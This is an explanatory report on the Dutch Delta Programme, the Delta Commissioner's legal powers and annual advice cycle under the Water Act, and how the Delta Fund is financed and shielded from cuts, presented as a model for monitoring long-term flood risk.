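# The Dutch Delta Commissioner and Delta Programme as a model for monitoring long-term risk

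## The flood problem and the origins of the Delta Programme

The Delta Programme is the annual national plan of the Dutch state, provinces, municipalities and water boards for flood protection, fresh water and climate-proof land use. A government commissioner, the Delta Commissioner, proposes it each year and reports on its progress. The national measures are paid for from a separate budget, the Delta Fund. The Delta Act, which came into force on 1 January 2012, gave all three a basis in law. Earlier Dutch flood policy was largely a response to floods that had already happened. The Delta Programme came out of an advisory report that the government requested without waiting for a flood, and most of its distinctive design features stem from that origin.

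### What can flood

A quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, according to *Dutch to Boost Flood Protection Measures* (2008), a news report reposted by Wild Singapore News. The share of land understates the exposure, because people and business are concentrated in the low part. *Working together with water* (2008), the report of the Deltacommissie, the committee whose advice led to the programme, estimates that nearly 9 million people live there behind dikes and dunes, and that about 65% of national income is earned there. The area can flood from the North Sea, the Rhine and the Meuse, and the large lakes. Fresh water can also run short. When the rivers are low and the sea is high, salt water pushes inland along the rivers and through the subsoil, and farms, shipping and drinking-water supply suffer.

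The committee used an estimate that put the potential damage from flooding in all diked areas at about €190 billion. For 2100, the figure was €3,700 billion, assuming no further measures and a sea level 1.5 metres higher. Much of the increase comes from economic growth behind the dikes and from indirect damage such as interrupted business. The committee called these sums highly uncertain, but the upward direction is hard to dispute. As the economy behind a dike grows, the same breach causes more damage, even if the sea level does not change.

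On the night of 31 January to 1 February 1953, a storm surge broke the dikes in the southwestern Netherlands, causing a flood that shaped Dutch policy. It killed 1,835 people and covered 165,000 hectares, according to the Centre for Public Impact's case study *The Delta Act*. The Delta Programme's *Delta Commissioner commemorates flood disaster victims* (2015) reports that another 100,000 people lost their homes and possessions. An outline plan for the waters around the islands there dated from before the Second World War, according to Godfroy's *Banishing the water*, but there had been no decision to build it.

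Within a month of the flood, the minister had set up the first Delta Committee. A 1958 law ordered stronger flood defences and the closure of the sea inlets between the Western Scheldt and the Rotterdam Waterway. The dams and barriers that followed are known as the Delta Works. The committee also introduced a method the Dutch still use, which sets how safe an area should be by considering both the probability of a flood and its consequences, so that places with more to lose get stronger dikes.

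In the 2000s, the legal standards for the coast were still based on that work from the 1960s. An official audit, with results as of January 2006, found that 24% of the flood defences did not meet the standards, and the auditors could not reach a verdict on another 32%. For structures such as locks and sluices, the shares were 22% and 49%.

### Who manages the water

Four layers of government share responsibility for managing water. Nationally, a minister, currently the Minister of Infrastructure and Water Management, answers to Parliament for water policy. The ministry's executive agency, Rijkswaterstaat, designs, builds and manages the national works. Provinces set the main lines of regional water policy and the related land use. Water boards, which are elected regional authorities with their own taxes, manage the regional waters and many of the dikes. Municipalities are involved mostly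 through local building and land-use decisions, which determine how much is built in places that could flood.

The water boards accounted for about €960 million of the roughly €1.2 billion a year that government spent on managing and maintaining flood defences and water supply around 2008, according to the Deltacommissie's breakdown. The Water Act links planning across the levels of government. The state adopts a national water plan, each province a regional plan and each water board a management plan, all on a six-year cycle.

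The Netherlands had plenty of water managers, but the committee thought the difficulty was that none of them was responsible for the whole long-term problem.

### What the Veerman committee feared

In September 2007 the cabinet appointed a second Delta Committee under Cees Veerman, a former minister. Its nine members were to advise on protecting the coast and the low-lying land behind it through 2100 and on to 2200. Veerman wrote in the foreword that the government had asked for advice "not because a disaster has occurred, but rather to avoid it". He added that the task was urgent even though the threat was not acute.

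The committee started work without a recent deadly flood in the Netherlands, but the country had been reminded of the risk. High river water in 1993 and 1995 had caused alarm, and the government cited those years when it defended the later bill. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. The committee noted that direct damage there to homes, government buildings and public infrastructure alone came to $27 billion, against an advance estimate of $16.8 billion for all potential damage. Late in 2006, the cabinet had also told the House that flood policy needed updating.

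The committee advised the government to plan for a sea-level rise, including land subsidence, of 0.65 to 1.3 metres by 2100 and 2 to 4 metres by 2200. These were plausible upper limits, not forecasts, and the committee called the 2200 range only indicative. It also recommended raising protection levels tenfold in all diked areas. A large part of the report deals with the concern that the work would not be kept up.

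The Deltacommissie gave several reasons for doubt. The public takes flood protection for granted and does not see it as urgent. Decisions on flood safety need a planning horizon of 50 to 100 years, but decisions on land use are often made with a horizon of only 10 to 25. Many bodies with competing interests share responsibility, so there is a risk that nobody accepts final responsibility or has the authority to make overall decisions. The Dutch make decisions by consensus, so any large project needs broad support, and public opinion increasingly favoured nature along the coast. Spending on dikes, which brings benefits in the distant future, competes with spending whose benefits voters can see soon.

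Three ideas run through that list, and they recur throughout the history of the programme.

*Monitoring* means measuring the same thing repeatedly to notice in time that a plan will stop being good enough. The committee explicitly asked for the sea level to be tracked carefully, and for policy to be tested against the latest findings and changed if necessary. But measuring does not oblige anyone to act. The 2006 audit was competent monitoring, yet the weak dikes were still weak when the committee wrote about them two years later.

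*Ownership of a risk* means that a particular person or office must make sure something is done about it and is accountable if nothing is. A risk can lack an owner even when a dozen authorities each do their part properly.

The *electoral-cycle problem* is that prevention costs money now, its benefits come decades later, and voters don't blame politicians for waiting. Engineers designed the Rhine dikes for a river discharge with a probability of 1 in 1,250 per year. If that probability stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such discharge in *n* years is 1 − (1 − 1/1250)ⁿ, which is about 0.3% over a four-year parliamentary term, about 4% over 50 years, and nearly 8% over a century. A minister who postpones the work will therefore almost certainly see no flood while in office and can spend the money on something else. The next minister faces the same odds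 and has the same political reason to postpone, and repeated postponement leaves the country with weak dikes.

Public trust makes this worse. According to the Centre for Public Impact, most Dutch people have little interest in discussing water because they are confident somebody is looking after it. Their confidence has been justified, but it means they put little pressure on anyone. Veerman told reporters at the launch that "the biggest danger is that we will not recognise the danger".

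The audit is consistent with the diagnosis, since the works fell short even of standards that everyone agreed were out of date. It does not prove that politicians had been putting things off, because defences can also fail a test when knowledge of waves and water levels improves. The committee's own report also contains a partial counterexample. In the nineteenth century the Dutch state paid for the North Sea Canal and the New Waterway, the shipping routes to Amsterdam and Rotterdam, and accepted large cost overruns, without a disaster to prompt it. However, the country expected to lose its trade to Hamburg and Antwerp if it did nothing. People living at the time would have felt that loss, whereas people today have no comparable stake in preventing a flood in 2090.

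### From advice to law

The committee argued that ordinary decision-making was in some respects not up to the task. It proposed a Delta Director to safeguard coherence and progress, a steering committee of ministers under the prime minister, a fund separate from the national budget, and a Delta Act to bring these together. It also suggested a permanent parliamentary committee on the subject.

The report came out on 3 September 2008, and the cabinet replied nine days later in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Verkeer en Waterstaat* (Tweede Kamer, 2008). The cabinet took the advice as its starting point, set up the steering group and promised a bill in 2009 to secure long-term continuity. The Delta Director became the Delta Commissioner. Some members of the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) thought this was too slow, and Koppejan and Boelhouwer proposed a motion asking the government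 to appoint the commissioner by the end of 2009.

The government created the post of Delta Commissioner by decree before the statute was in place. The decree, *Instellingsbesluit deltacommissaris* (2010), appeared in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, on 1 February 2010 and would lapse whenever the minister decided. The bill was due to go to the House that same day. Wim Kuijken also took office that day, the anniversary of the 1953 flood. From 1995 to 2010 he had been secretary-general, the highest civil servant, of three ministries in turn, the last of them the ministry responsible for water (Kiesraad, *W.J. (Wim) Kuijken MSc*). He laid a wreath at the flood monument in the morning. In an afternoon speech, which the Delta Programme published, he named three tasks: bringing the existing defences up to standard, revising the standards, and finding an answer to rising water and sinking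 land.

This order of events turned out to be useful because the cabinet fell later that month. The National Water Plan, which contained the first outline of the programme, became politically contested, and the Tweede Kamer had to wait for the next cabinet to answer its questions about the plan. Meanwhile, Kuijken had an office in The Hague with a staff of fifteen, and the first Delta Programme went to Parliament in September 2010. When the Tweede Kamer voted on the bill to give the programme a legal basis, the programme had already been running for almost seventeen months.

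In the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2010), the explanatory memorandum to the bill, the government justified legislating by arguing that a legal basis helps to hold a steady course on long-term tasks. The bill left out some of what the committee had proposed, including new rules on strategic land purchase and on compensation, which the government thought existing law covered. In a written exchange of February 2011, the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2011), the government welcomed the interest of eight parliamentary parties.

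On 28 June 2011 the House adopted the bill unanimously. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen* (2011) shows that the parties split over several amendments, and that three motions, one of them about the Delta Commissioner, had support only from the PVV, Geert Wilders's party. The Senate passed the bill without debate on 29 November, and the act appeared in the official journal on 20 December.

The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the committee had solved the electoral-cycle problem. The House had also passed the Water Act unanimously in March 2008, before the committee had reported, so agreement on water law was not unusual. The vote also required nobody to give up very much in 2011. Dutch Water Sector's *Dutch parliament adopts unique Delta act for protection against climate change* explains that until 2020 the new fund would receive money already reserved for water in another fund, and that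 the promised sum of at least €1 billion a year would start only after that. A harder test would come when the programme had to compete with other spending under cabinets that had not created it.

The Delta Act is legally an amendment to the Water Act, which an ordinary majority in both houses of parliament can change. The Centre for Public Impact says the act put the programme into the Dutch constitution, but that would give it far stronger protection than it has.

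The resulting arrangement has five parts. The Delta Commissioner comes closest to owning the long-term risk, although the minister remains politically responsible. The Delta Fund keeps money for water separate from other spending. Legal safety standards specify how much protection the main flood defences must give. Planners watch for adaptation tipping points, the amounts of change at which the present strategy no longer meets its objective. Monitoring and review, through a standing group of experts and a reassessment every six years, are meant to detect an approaching tipping point while there is still time to build.

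## The Delta Commissioner's powers and the yearly cycle of advice and reply

The Delta Commissioner may propose, advise and ask for data, and the cabinet must state in writing what it did with the advice. The minister takes the decisions, and Parliament approves the funding. Articles 3.6a to 3.6e of the Water Act set up the office. Articles 4.9 and 4.10 set up the yearly cycle, which gives the office most of its influence.

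### The five articles on the office

Only the Dutch text, published in the official journal as *Deltawet waterveiligheid en zoetwatervoorziening* (Staatsblad, 2011), is binding. Readers abroad are more likely to find the Delta Programme's unofficial translation, *Delta Act water safety and fresh water supply* (2011), which is imprecise in a few important places.

Article 3.6a places a government commissioner for the Delta Programme directly under the minister. A government commissioner (*regeringscommissaris*) is someone the cabinet gives a particular task outside the ordinary ranks of a ministry. The appointment requires the agreement of the council of ministers and a royal decree, which the King signs and a minister answers for. In the explanatory memorandum to the Tweede Kamer, the government explained that the whole council is involved because several ministers share responsibility for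 carrying out the programme, so the commissioner needs their support. Suspension and dismissal also require a royal decree.

The commissioner's term is at most seven years, renewable once. The government's bill had no such limit. Van Veldhoven (2011), a member of the House, proposed it in *Amendement van het lid Van Veldhoven* eight days before the vote, arguing that so important an office needed a clearer legal framework. The amendment's explanation does not mention elections, but seven years is longer than a four-year parliamentary term, so a commissioner who serves the full seven years will be in office during at least one general election. However, seven years is only the maximum, and a cabinet that wanted more control could appoint a commissioner for two years.

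Under Article 3.6b, the commissioner's task is to promote the preparation and implementation of the Delta Programme. He makes a yearly proposal to the ministers concerned and encourages consultation with authorities, companies and civil-society organisations. He also monitors the work's progress, and reports and advises on it.

The commissioner's right to information under article 3.6c is narrower than the translation suggests. In the translation, he can obtain from ministers "all information" necessary for the programme. In the Dutch text, he can obtain only the data that others must already supply to those ministers by law. This excludes, for example, an internal cost estimate that no one is legally required to send to the minister. The article also does not let him demand information directly from a water board, a province or a company. The right is limited partly because the provinces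 and water boards had worried during the consultation about a new layer of reporting, and the government promised that the commissioner would rely on existing reports as far as possible.

Article 3.6d requires the commissioner to meet regularly with the provinces, water boards and municipalities involved. The agenda must cover at least the progress of the work and proposals for new measures. The bill had named only the provinces and water boards, with municipalities attending by invitation. The final text treats all three equally, which is sensible because municipalities have a say over building.

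Article 3.6e bars the commissioner from other posts in water management, nature, environment or spatial quality, whether in public administration, the civil service or the private sector. This article also changed on its way through Parliament, with one general sentence replacing the bill's list of forbidden posts. The list included member of parliament, minister, mayor, provincial executive and water-board chair, and the memorandum gave a reason for each group. A member of parliament, for example, would have to approve the commissioner's own programme, and an official of a regional authority would have to follow that authority's instructions.

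When Co Verdaas became commissioner in 2023, he kept his chair in urban area development at Delft, according to TU Delft's *Professor Co Verdaas new Delta Programme Commissioner* (2023). That field is close to spatial quality. The appointment went ahead, though it is open to interpretation whether a university chair counts as a public-administrative or civil-service post under the statutory article.

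### What "independent" means here

TU Delft called Verdaas "an independent government commissioner", and in a 2025 position paper for the House he signed off as the "independent" Delta Commissioner (Deltacommissaris in Dutch). The word "independent" does not occur in articles 3.6a to 3.6e. The translation describes the office as "under the direct responsibility of the Minister", and the Dutch phrase means much the same.

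The dismissal clause is the weakest point. Article 3.6a names no grounds on which the cabinet may remove a commissioner, so the Delta Act does not protect one whose advice has become unwelcome, though general employment law may. The article also lets the minister set further rules on appointment, suspension and dismissal by ministerial regulation.

In its memorandum, the government places the commissioner under the minister's direct responsibility, but a few paragraphs later it gives his "independent position" as the reason he may not hold certain other posts. The earlier decree, Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Besluit betreffende de instelling van de deltacommissaris* (2010), makes the government's intention clearer. Under its explanatory notes, the commissioner advises the minister independently of the "standing organisation", meaning the ministry's own hierarchy. A director-general's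 warning normally passes through several superiors, any of whom can soften it. The commissioner has his own staff to write his warnings and sends them straight to the minister. He is therefore independent of the civil service, and article 3.6e adds some independence from the water boards and other interested parties, but he is not independent of the cabinet.

In June 2011, De Mos (2011), in *Motie van het lid De Mos*, asked the government to ensure that the commissioner could not belong to a political party or to the general assembly of a province or municipality. This is very probably the motion on the commissioner that only Wilders's party supported in the vote on the act. If it had passed, Verdaas, who once sat in the House for the Labour Party and served briefly as a state secretary, might have had to give up any party membership.

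In the Netherlands School of Public Administration's official chronicle of how the post came about, Mark van Twist and three colleagues described the post as "a free role removed from ministerial responsibility and political intervention", with its own budget. Delta Programme's *Netherlands School of Public Administration publishes chronicle about Delta Commissioner* reproduces the passage. The description is legally wrong, because the minister is responsible for the commissioner, as the memorandum states explicitly. It better describes how the founders hoped the role would feel. A directorate of the responsible ministry commissioned the chronicle.

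According to the chronicle, the design was unusual. The Netherlands had had only a handful of government commissioners with a policy task since the Second World War, and the Delta Act was the first law to provide for one. After the cabinet fell, Parliament declared the bill controversial, which meant leaving it to the next cabinet. The vote that followed was unanimous, and the chronicle concludes from this that everyone wanted the office, "or at least something that no one opposed". The second description is probably more accurate, because an office with so few powers gave people little to oppose.

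Commissioners have been franker than their legal position suggests. In his 2025 position paper, Verdaas told members of the House that there was not enough money to strengthen the dikes, implying that the minister he works under had not arranged enough. The dismissal clause has not been used so far. The first two commissioners retired, and Verdaas was still in office in September 2026.

### What the commissioner cannot do

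The commissioner cannot issue orders. If a province stalls, he can suggest that the province or a minister use their powers, and the Delta Programme still officially describes his role this way. His suggestions are not binding. The office has no authority in an emergency either, since the government specified in the memorandum that the usual authorities remain responsible for dealing with a dike breach.

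The commissioner can spend money only on his own bureau, and the minister manages the Delta Fund. The 2010 decree limited the commissioner's budget to items such as housing, computers and communication, and excluded the programme's costs. The ministry paid for the bureau at first, but under the act the Delta Fund pays for it.

The commissioner has no veto, and the minister decides whether to adopt his proposal unchanged or depart from it. In the early years, the commissioner could attend the ministerial steering group, chaired by the prime minister, as an expert in an advisory role. Today he may attend a sub-council of the cabinet on the same terms. He has no right of his own to address Parliament, but Article 69 of the constitution lets a minister bring someone to assist in a debate. Under the decree, the commissioner could then speak about facts and circumstances if the minister asked him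 to.

The 2009 consultation on the draft bill exposed these gaps. Several advisory councils, the municipalities, the provinces and the water boards asked whether the commissioner would have enough *doorzettingsmacht*, the power to push a decision through when others hold it up. The contractors' association wanted the commissioner to have more powers. A committee on water legislation saw no need for new powers, but thought the commissioner should be able to exercise some of the minister's powers on the minister's behalf and have a right to speak in Parliament.

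The government answered by writing the three tasks into article 3.6b and the powers to get data and hold consultations into the next two articles. It gave the commissioner no power to override anyone, but it promised direct access to the ministers concerned. The decree already let the commissioner propose items for the agenda of the cabinet's sub-council. This matters a good deal for an adviser, because ministers are under little pressure to deal with a problem that never reaches the agenda.

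The critics were arguably wrong. Water boards and provinces have their own elected assemblies and legal duties. If the commissioner could overrule them, they would have reason to guard their information and fight his appointment, and he depends on their cooperation for nearly everything he proposes. *Op Peil*, the statutory evaluation of the act by Veld, van Vliet-Kuiper and colleagues (2016), supports this view. It found that cooperation on an equal footing and joint fact-finding, in which the parties establish the facts together before they argue over measures, had mattered even more to the programme's success than its legal basis.

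That finding deserves some caution because much of the praise in the evaluation came from the "water community", the circle of officials and administrators who run the programme. The evaluators also worked under the auspices of a consultancy within the Dutch civil service, and the council of ministers appoints its consultants. However, the evaluators did warn that the water community could become self-satisfied and inward-looking.

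### Whether the articles have changed since 2012

Veld and colleagues advised against amending the act in 2016, but asked the cabinet to consider adding climate-proof land use, the programme's third theme, to article 4.9 in due course. That theme had no legal basis because the act covers only flood protection and fresh water. The act provided for a single evaluation, and they also recommended repeating it periodically.

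On 1 January 2024, the Environment and Planning Act absorbed much of Dutch legislation on planning, environment and water, but the provisions on the programme and the fund stayed in the Water Act. The cabinet submitted Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2025* in September 2024 under article 4.10 of that act. The budget law of 19 February 2025, *vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2025* (2025), is still based on articles 7.22a to 7.22d, which govern the fund.

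An earlier amendment (Staatsblad, 2020) added two words to the fund's rules so that certain other spending could also take the form of subsidies, but did not change the rules on the commissioner. This evidence does not prove that the wording of articles 3.6a to 3.6e is exactly as it was in 2012, though the Delta Programme's own description of the office closely matches the original text.

### One year under articles 4.9 and 4.10

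The commissioner makes a proposal for the Delta Programme, but the programme itself legally belongs to the cabinet. Article 4.9 requires the programme to show how the cabinet took account of the proposal and of the commissioner's other advice. This duty to reply is a single sentence in the statute and sets no standard for a good answer, so a cabinet could reject the advice in one paragraph and still comply.

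The same article fixes how far ahead the programme must look:

- For the next six years, it lists the measures to be carried out and the money available for them, in as much detail as is reasonably possible, with construction kept apart from management and maintenance.
- For the twelve years after that, it gives an indication of the measures or kinds of measures the government expects, and of the money that will *presumably* be available if policy does not change.

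The translation is misleading on the second item as well. It omits "presumably", and so turns an estimate into something close to a promise.

On a plain reading, the 2026 programme covers 2026 to 2031 in detail and 2032 to 2043 in outline. Eighteen years is long for a budget document but short compared with the 50 to 100 years that the Deltacommissie wanted for flood-safety decisions. The Delta Act partly closes this gap by requiring the national water plan to include a vision covering at least forty years. The detailed part of the schedule extends past the next election, so a minister who drops a project from it has to do so visibly, in the following year's edition.

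According to the government's memorandum, the commissioner gathers information from the ministries and regional authorities and sends the minister a proposal that includes costs. The minister adopts or changes the proposal and takes it to the ministerial steering group, and the council of ministers then approves it. Under article 4.10, the minister submits the approved programme to Parliament together with the Delta Fund's budget for the new year.

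That timing probably helps the commissioner more than any of his formal powers. Members of parliament receive his advice, the cabinet's reply and the budget on the same day, so they can see at once whether a favourable reply comes with funding. If the advice arrived in March, the cabinet could welcome it and let it be forgotten before the budget.

Parliament votes on the fund's budget but not separately on the programme. The government argued that by adopting the budget, the House also implicitly approves the programme and so decides what the commissioner works on that year. After the debate, the minister must write to both houses with his conclusions from it about carrying out the programme, and these become part of the programme. The commissioner also advises the minister in the spring, before the day in May when the cabinet accounts to the House for the past year's spending.

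### The 2026 programme as an example

*Aanbieding Deltaprogramma 2026 en conceptkabinetsreactie DP2026 aan RFL* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2025), the civil servants' decision note for the minister, describes what happened before the public part began. In the table, the RFL is a sub-council of ministers and the CFL is the committee that prepares its business.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
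| 17 June 2025 | The CFL receives a draft of the 2026 programme |
| 19 August 2025 | The CFL discusses the draft cabinet reply to the commissioner's advice |
| 21 August 2025 | The ministry's water directorate asks the minister to approve the draft reply, by 26 August |
| 2 September 2025 | Date set for the RFL to consider the programme and the reply |
| 16 September 2025 | Budget Day: the minister sends both to Parliament |

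By 21 August the note already stated that the cabinet endorsed the commissioner's recommendations in essence, although ministers were not due to discuss them for another twelve days. Officials had cleared the wording with eight other ministries, including Agriculture and Health. The Ministry of Finance is not on that list, which is odd because the advice concerned long-term finance, but it may have commented by another route.

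On 16 September the minister, Robert Tieman, sent the reply to the House. In Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025), he described the whole programme as the commissioner's yearly proposal, made in close cooperation with the regional authorities, and said it had broad support. So in practice there is now little distinction between the commissioner's proposal and the cabinet's programme. The partners have considered the contents before they reach the cabinet, which leaves the cabinet little to dispute.

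The commissioner's own views are clearer in the separate advice that accompanies the programme. That year he advised the cabinet to start a study of long-term finance, cooperation across sectors and what coalitions in society could contribute. The cabinet agreed and promised a proposal for the study's design "in the short term", but gave no end date.

In its written questions on the reply, the House committee first asked when the House could expect the study (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen*, 2025). The minister answered on 23 January 2026, more than four months after Budget Day, according to a list of letters in the papers of the Tweede Kamer. That delay is fairly ordinary for Dutch budgets. The law adopting the fund's 2025 budget is dated seven weeks into that year.

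The procedure worked as the statute requires. The advice reached the cabinet, the cabinet replied in public and on time, and members of parliament pressed for a date. But this was an easy test, because the commissioner had asked only for a study, and agreeing to one commits the cabinet to very little.

### Kuijken, Glas and Verdaas

Wim Kuijken was Delta Commissioner for almost nine years, until he retired at the end of 2018. His main proposal, in 2014, was a set of national choices on flood safety, fresh water and land use, called the delta decisions, along with a preferred strategy for each region. The cabinet adopted them, and the state and regional authorities wrote them into agreements and policy plans. New flood standards followed, which Veld and colleagues believed would not have come about without the programme. Their judgement can't be tested directly, but they had interviewed many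 of the people involved.

Kuijken relied on the yearly deadline to get decisions made. The evaluators wrote that the "compelling rhythm" of the annual programme forced dozens of authorities to agree on something every September. They also found that the 2014 decisions were not quite finished, and that the partners had put off part of the detailed work to meet the deadline. The regional project teams then shrank just as responsibility moved to the regions, and the switch from planning to building went rather slowly.

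Peter Glas took over from Wim Kuijken as Delta Commissioner on 1 January 2019. He had chaired the water board De Dommel since 2003 (Delta Programme, *Peter Glas to take over from Wim Kuijken with effect from*, 2018). He left before completing a seven-year term because he had reached retirement age (Delta Programme, *Peter Glas to resign as Delta Commissioner in December*, 2023). The cabinet sent Parliament its reply to his last programme (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Deltaprogramma 2024*, 2023) on 19 September 2023, about ten weeks before he handed over.

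Glas warned that the budgets for strengthening the dikes were tight. He does not seem to have secured enough money, because his successor repeated the warning a year later.

That successor, Verdaas, started on 1 December 2023. Like Glas, he came from a water board, having chaired Rivierenland as its dike-warden. He has already dealt with four ministers: Harbers, who welcomed his appointment, then Madlener, Tieman and Karremans. He provides some continuity from one year's advice to the next, though this doesn't show that the office keeps policy steady when ministers change.

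In September 2024, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Deltacommissaris*, the commissioner advised the cabinet to agree on growth of the Delta Fund's budgets, arrange the training of enough workers, and clarify what is allowed on land reserved for storing water. In 2025 he told the House that the money fell short, but his formal advice that September was milder and asked only for the study. The cabinet accepted this request in full. It looks as if a commissioner without power learns to ask only for what the cabinet will grant, though one year's advice is weak evidence.

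In 2026 he asked for much more. On 7 September he gave Karremans the results of the programme's six-yearly review and said the country had to double its annual spending on water, from roughly €11 billion to more than €22 billion, according to IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns*. This was eight days before Budget Day, so the figure was in the news before the cabinet presented its budget. The cabinet could hardly meet a request of that size by endorsing it in a letter.

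## How the Delta Fund works and how far it is protected from cuts

The request of September 2026 covered water spending by every layer of government. The Delta Fund is the state's share, about €2 billion a year. The law requires the fund's separate budget to be spent on water but doesn't set the amount, so a cabinet can cut the fund by paying less into it.

### The four articles on the fund

Article 7.22a of the Water Act, as published in Staatsblad in 2011, creates the fund to pay for flood-protection and freshwater measures and the related data and studies. Article 7.22b makes it a *begrotingsfonds* (budget fund), a chapter of the state budget with its own income and spending. The minister manages it, and it has no board or invested capital. The money for a dike in 2035 is planned but not yet set aside, and a later minister still has to pay it in, although the regional broadcaster Omroep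 Archipel calls the fund the government's savings pot.

Under Article 7.22c, the fund receives contributions from the ministry's own budget, other state budgets and third parties, plus other receipts. The ministry's contribution is by far the largest. The Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds (J) voor het jaar 2026* (2026), the spring amendment to the fund's budget, starts from planned spending of €1,924 million in 2026. Only about €167 million of that was to come from outside, nearly all of it from the water boards as their share of the Flood Protection Programme, through which they and the state strengthen dikes.

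Under article 7.22d the fund can pay for building, maintaining and operating the state's waterworks. It can also subsidise works owned by others, such as the water boards' dikes, and spend money abroad in the basins of the Ems, Meuse, Rhine and Scheldt. It can pay for the Delta Commissioner's office, but not for the Dutch Caribbean islands. In April 2026 members of parliament asked why the fund leaves out Bonaire, which needs coastal protection and whose climate case against the state had just led to a court ruling. The minister answered in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag houdende een lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that the Water Act applies only to the European Netherlands and that the islands are funded through other channels.

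The law lists data and studies among the fund's purposes, so a minister can pay for monitoring from the same budget as the dikes. In 2026 the two budget lines for study costs came to about €40 million, or 2% of the total, but no law reserves that share. In 2025 the government told the Senate (Eerste Kamer) that a separate research budget had added nothing in practice, because ongoing programmes, the fund's free investment money or the ministry's policy budget had paid for the research anyway. This works while there is free money, but when there is none, studies have to compete with construction projects for funding.

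### Purpose, carry-over and amount

The Delta Fund is ring-fenced, but that word can refer to what the money may be spent on, what happens to unspent money, or how much money there is.

The law limits what the Delta Fund can be spent on, so a minister cannot use it to resurface a motorway. Article III of the Delta Act allows some experiments with spending on other policy goals, but only where they are directly connected with the water works and receipts cover the cost. Parliament can change the fund's purpose by ordinary law, as it did with Staatsblad's *Wet van 5 februari 2020 tot wijziging van de Waterwet* (2020), which let the fund subsidise local and regional authorities that deal with flooding from heavy rain. That was a sensible addition, but it gave more authorities a claim on the fund.

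The law also protects unspent money. Article 7.22c adds any surplus at the end of a year to the fund's next budget. This matters for dikes because a permit or a lawsuit can easily delay a project by a year, and under an ordinary annual budget the minister of finance could take back most of the unspent money. Deficits also carry over, and the last paragraph of article 7.22d deducts them from the next year's budget.

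The law does not protect the amount of money in the fund. The four articles on the fund contain no sum, minimum, share of national income or rule on inflation. Article 7.22c names the ministry's contribution as a source of income without setting its size, so a very small contribution would be legal. Parliament adopts the fund's budget one year at a time, and the figures for the thirteen years after that are the cabinet's plan, which the next cabinet can change.

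A cabinet that wants the money for something else can't take it out of the fund, but it can easily lower the contribution and spend the difference elsewhere. Either would have the same effect on a water board waiting for a subsidy.

The separate budget still has some effect. In the Tweede Kamer papers on the 2022 budget, the government defended a separate fund for water by saying it helps achieve the purposes of the Water Act. A more practical advantage is that members of the Tweede Kamer can see a cut and object to it, because they vote on the fund as its own budget, with every shift between years shown in a table.

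### From €1 billion a year to 2050

The promise behind the Delta Act was at least €1 billion a year from 2020. The Delta Programme's English explanation of the act puts the average at more than €1.25 billion a year until 2037, with over 55% for investment and the rest for maintenance and overheads. The 2026 edition of the Deltaprogramma gives €27.3 billion for 2026 to 2039, a little over €1.9 billion a year. Dutch prices have risen by much less than 90% since 2011, so the fund as a whole has kept the promise even after inflation. This is the best argument that a separate fund protects the amount in practice, even though the law does not.

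But much of that money pays for things outside the Delta Programme. The draft budget for 2026 divided it as follows, in millions of euros:

| Part of the fund | 2026 | 2026–2039 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in flood protection | 613.5 | 8,079.6 |
| Investment in fresh water | 58.4 | 167.2 |
| Operation, maintenance and renewal | 486.9 | 8,336.4 |
| Experiments under article III | 90.2 | 869.8 |
| Overheads, reserves and other | 421.4 | 8,408.9 |
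| Investment in water quality | 253.6 | 1,425.5 |
| Total | 1,924.1 | 27,287.2 |

Maintenance and water quality don't count towards the Delta Programme. Of the fund's €1.9 billion in 2026, about €0.7 billion was for the programme's goals. Over the period to 2039, the programme's share is €12.0 billion out of €27.3 billion. Fresh water gets very little, and nothing from 2030, so later freshwater measures will depend on the fund's reserves or a new decision. Investment money that the cabinet has not yet assigned comes to €831 million over fourteen years, or 3% of the total.

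Each year the cabinet adds one year to the end of the plan. When it added 2038, the fund gained about €1.9 billion, as the minister explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024). Most of this went immediately to running costs and long-term programmes, which left €473 million for new investment.

The Delta Commissioner puts the fund's total for 2015–2050 at roughly €29 billion. This consists of €12.0 billion budgeted for 2026–2039, an expected €11.0 billion for 2040–2050, and the money provided since 2015, which by subtraction is about €6 billion. No cabinet has budgeted the €11 billion. It amounts to €1 billion a year, compared with about €0.86 billion a year in the plan up to 2039, so the estimate assumes that future cabinets will set aside somewhat more each year than the present one.

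### Inflation and the shrinking budget

Dutch ministries normally receive a yearly price adjustment (*prijsbijstelling*) that raises their budgets in line with inflation. The cabinet can withhold all or part of it, which cuts budgets in real terms without lowering the stated amounts.

It did so in the 2026 budget round, when it decided to withhold part of the 2026 adjustment from 2028 onwards. Under the spring amendment, the adjustment adds €41.3 million to the fund in 2026, €50.3 million in 2027 and €29.3 million in 2028. This raises the budget by a little over 2% in 2026 and 2027 and about 1.5% in 2028. If the rate had stayed above 2%, the fund would have received about €13 million more a year. The loss is small but recurs every year, and withholding part of a later adjustment would add to it.

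Here is an example with round numbers. Take a fund with €1.9 billion a year, costs that rise by 3% a year, and a cabinet that withholds the adjustment completely for one four-year term. After *n* years without indexation, a fixed budget *B* buys as much as *B* / (1.03)ⁿ did at the start:

- after one year, €1.84 billion
- after two years, €1.79 billion
- after three years, €1.74 billion
- after four years, €1.69 billion

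The fund has lost 11% of its buying power without anyone having to defend a cut. If the next cabinet resumes full indexation but does not make up the loss, the fund will stay about €210 million a year short, in the prices of the starting year, for the rest of the plan. Over fourteen years the total loss is about €2.7 billion, or a tenth of the fund's planned spending.

This invented case is harsher than what happened, since the actual cabinet withheld only part of one year's adjustment. But 3% may be too low for dikes. The 2026 Deltaprogramma reported that the estimates for sixteen dike projects about to start construction had risen by a total of around €415 million in a year, as much as the Flood Protection Programme plans to spend annually. The programme cautioned that the sixteen might not be typical. It attributed a good part of the rise to rules about nitrogen, PFAS (persistent chemical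 pollutants) and protected nature, which a general price adjustment doesn't compensate for.

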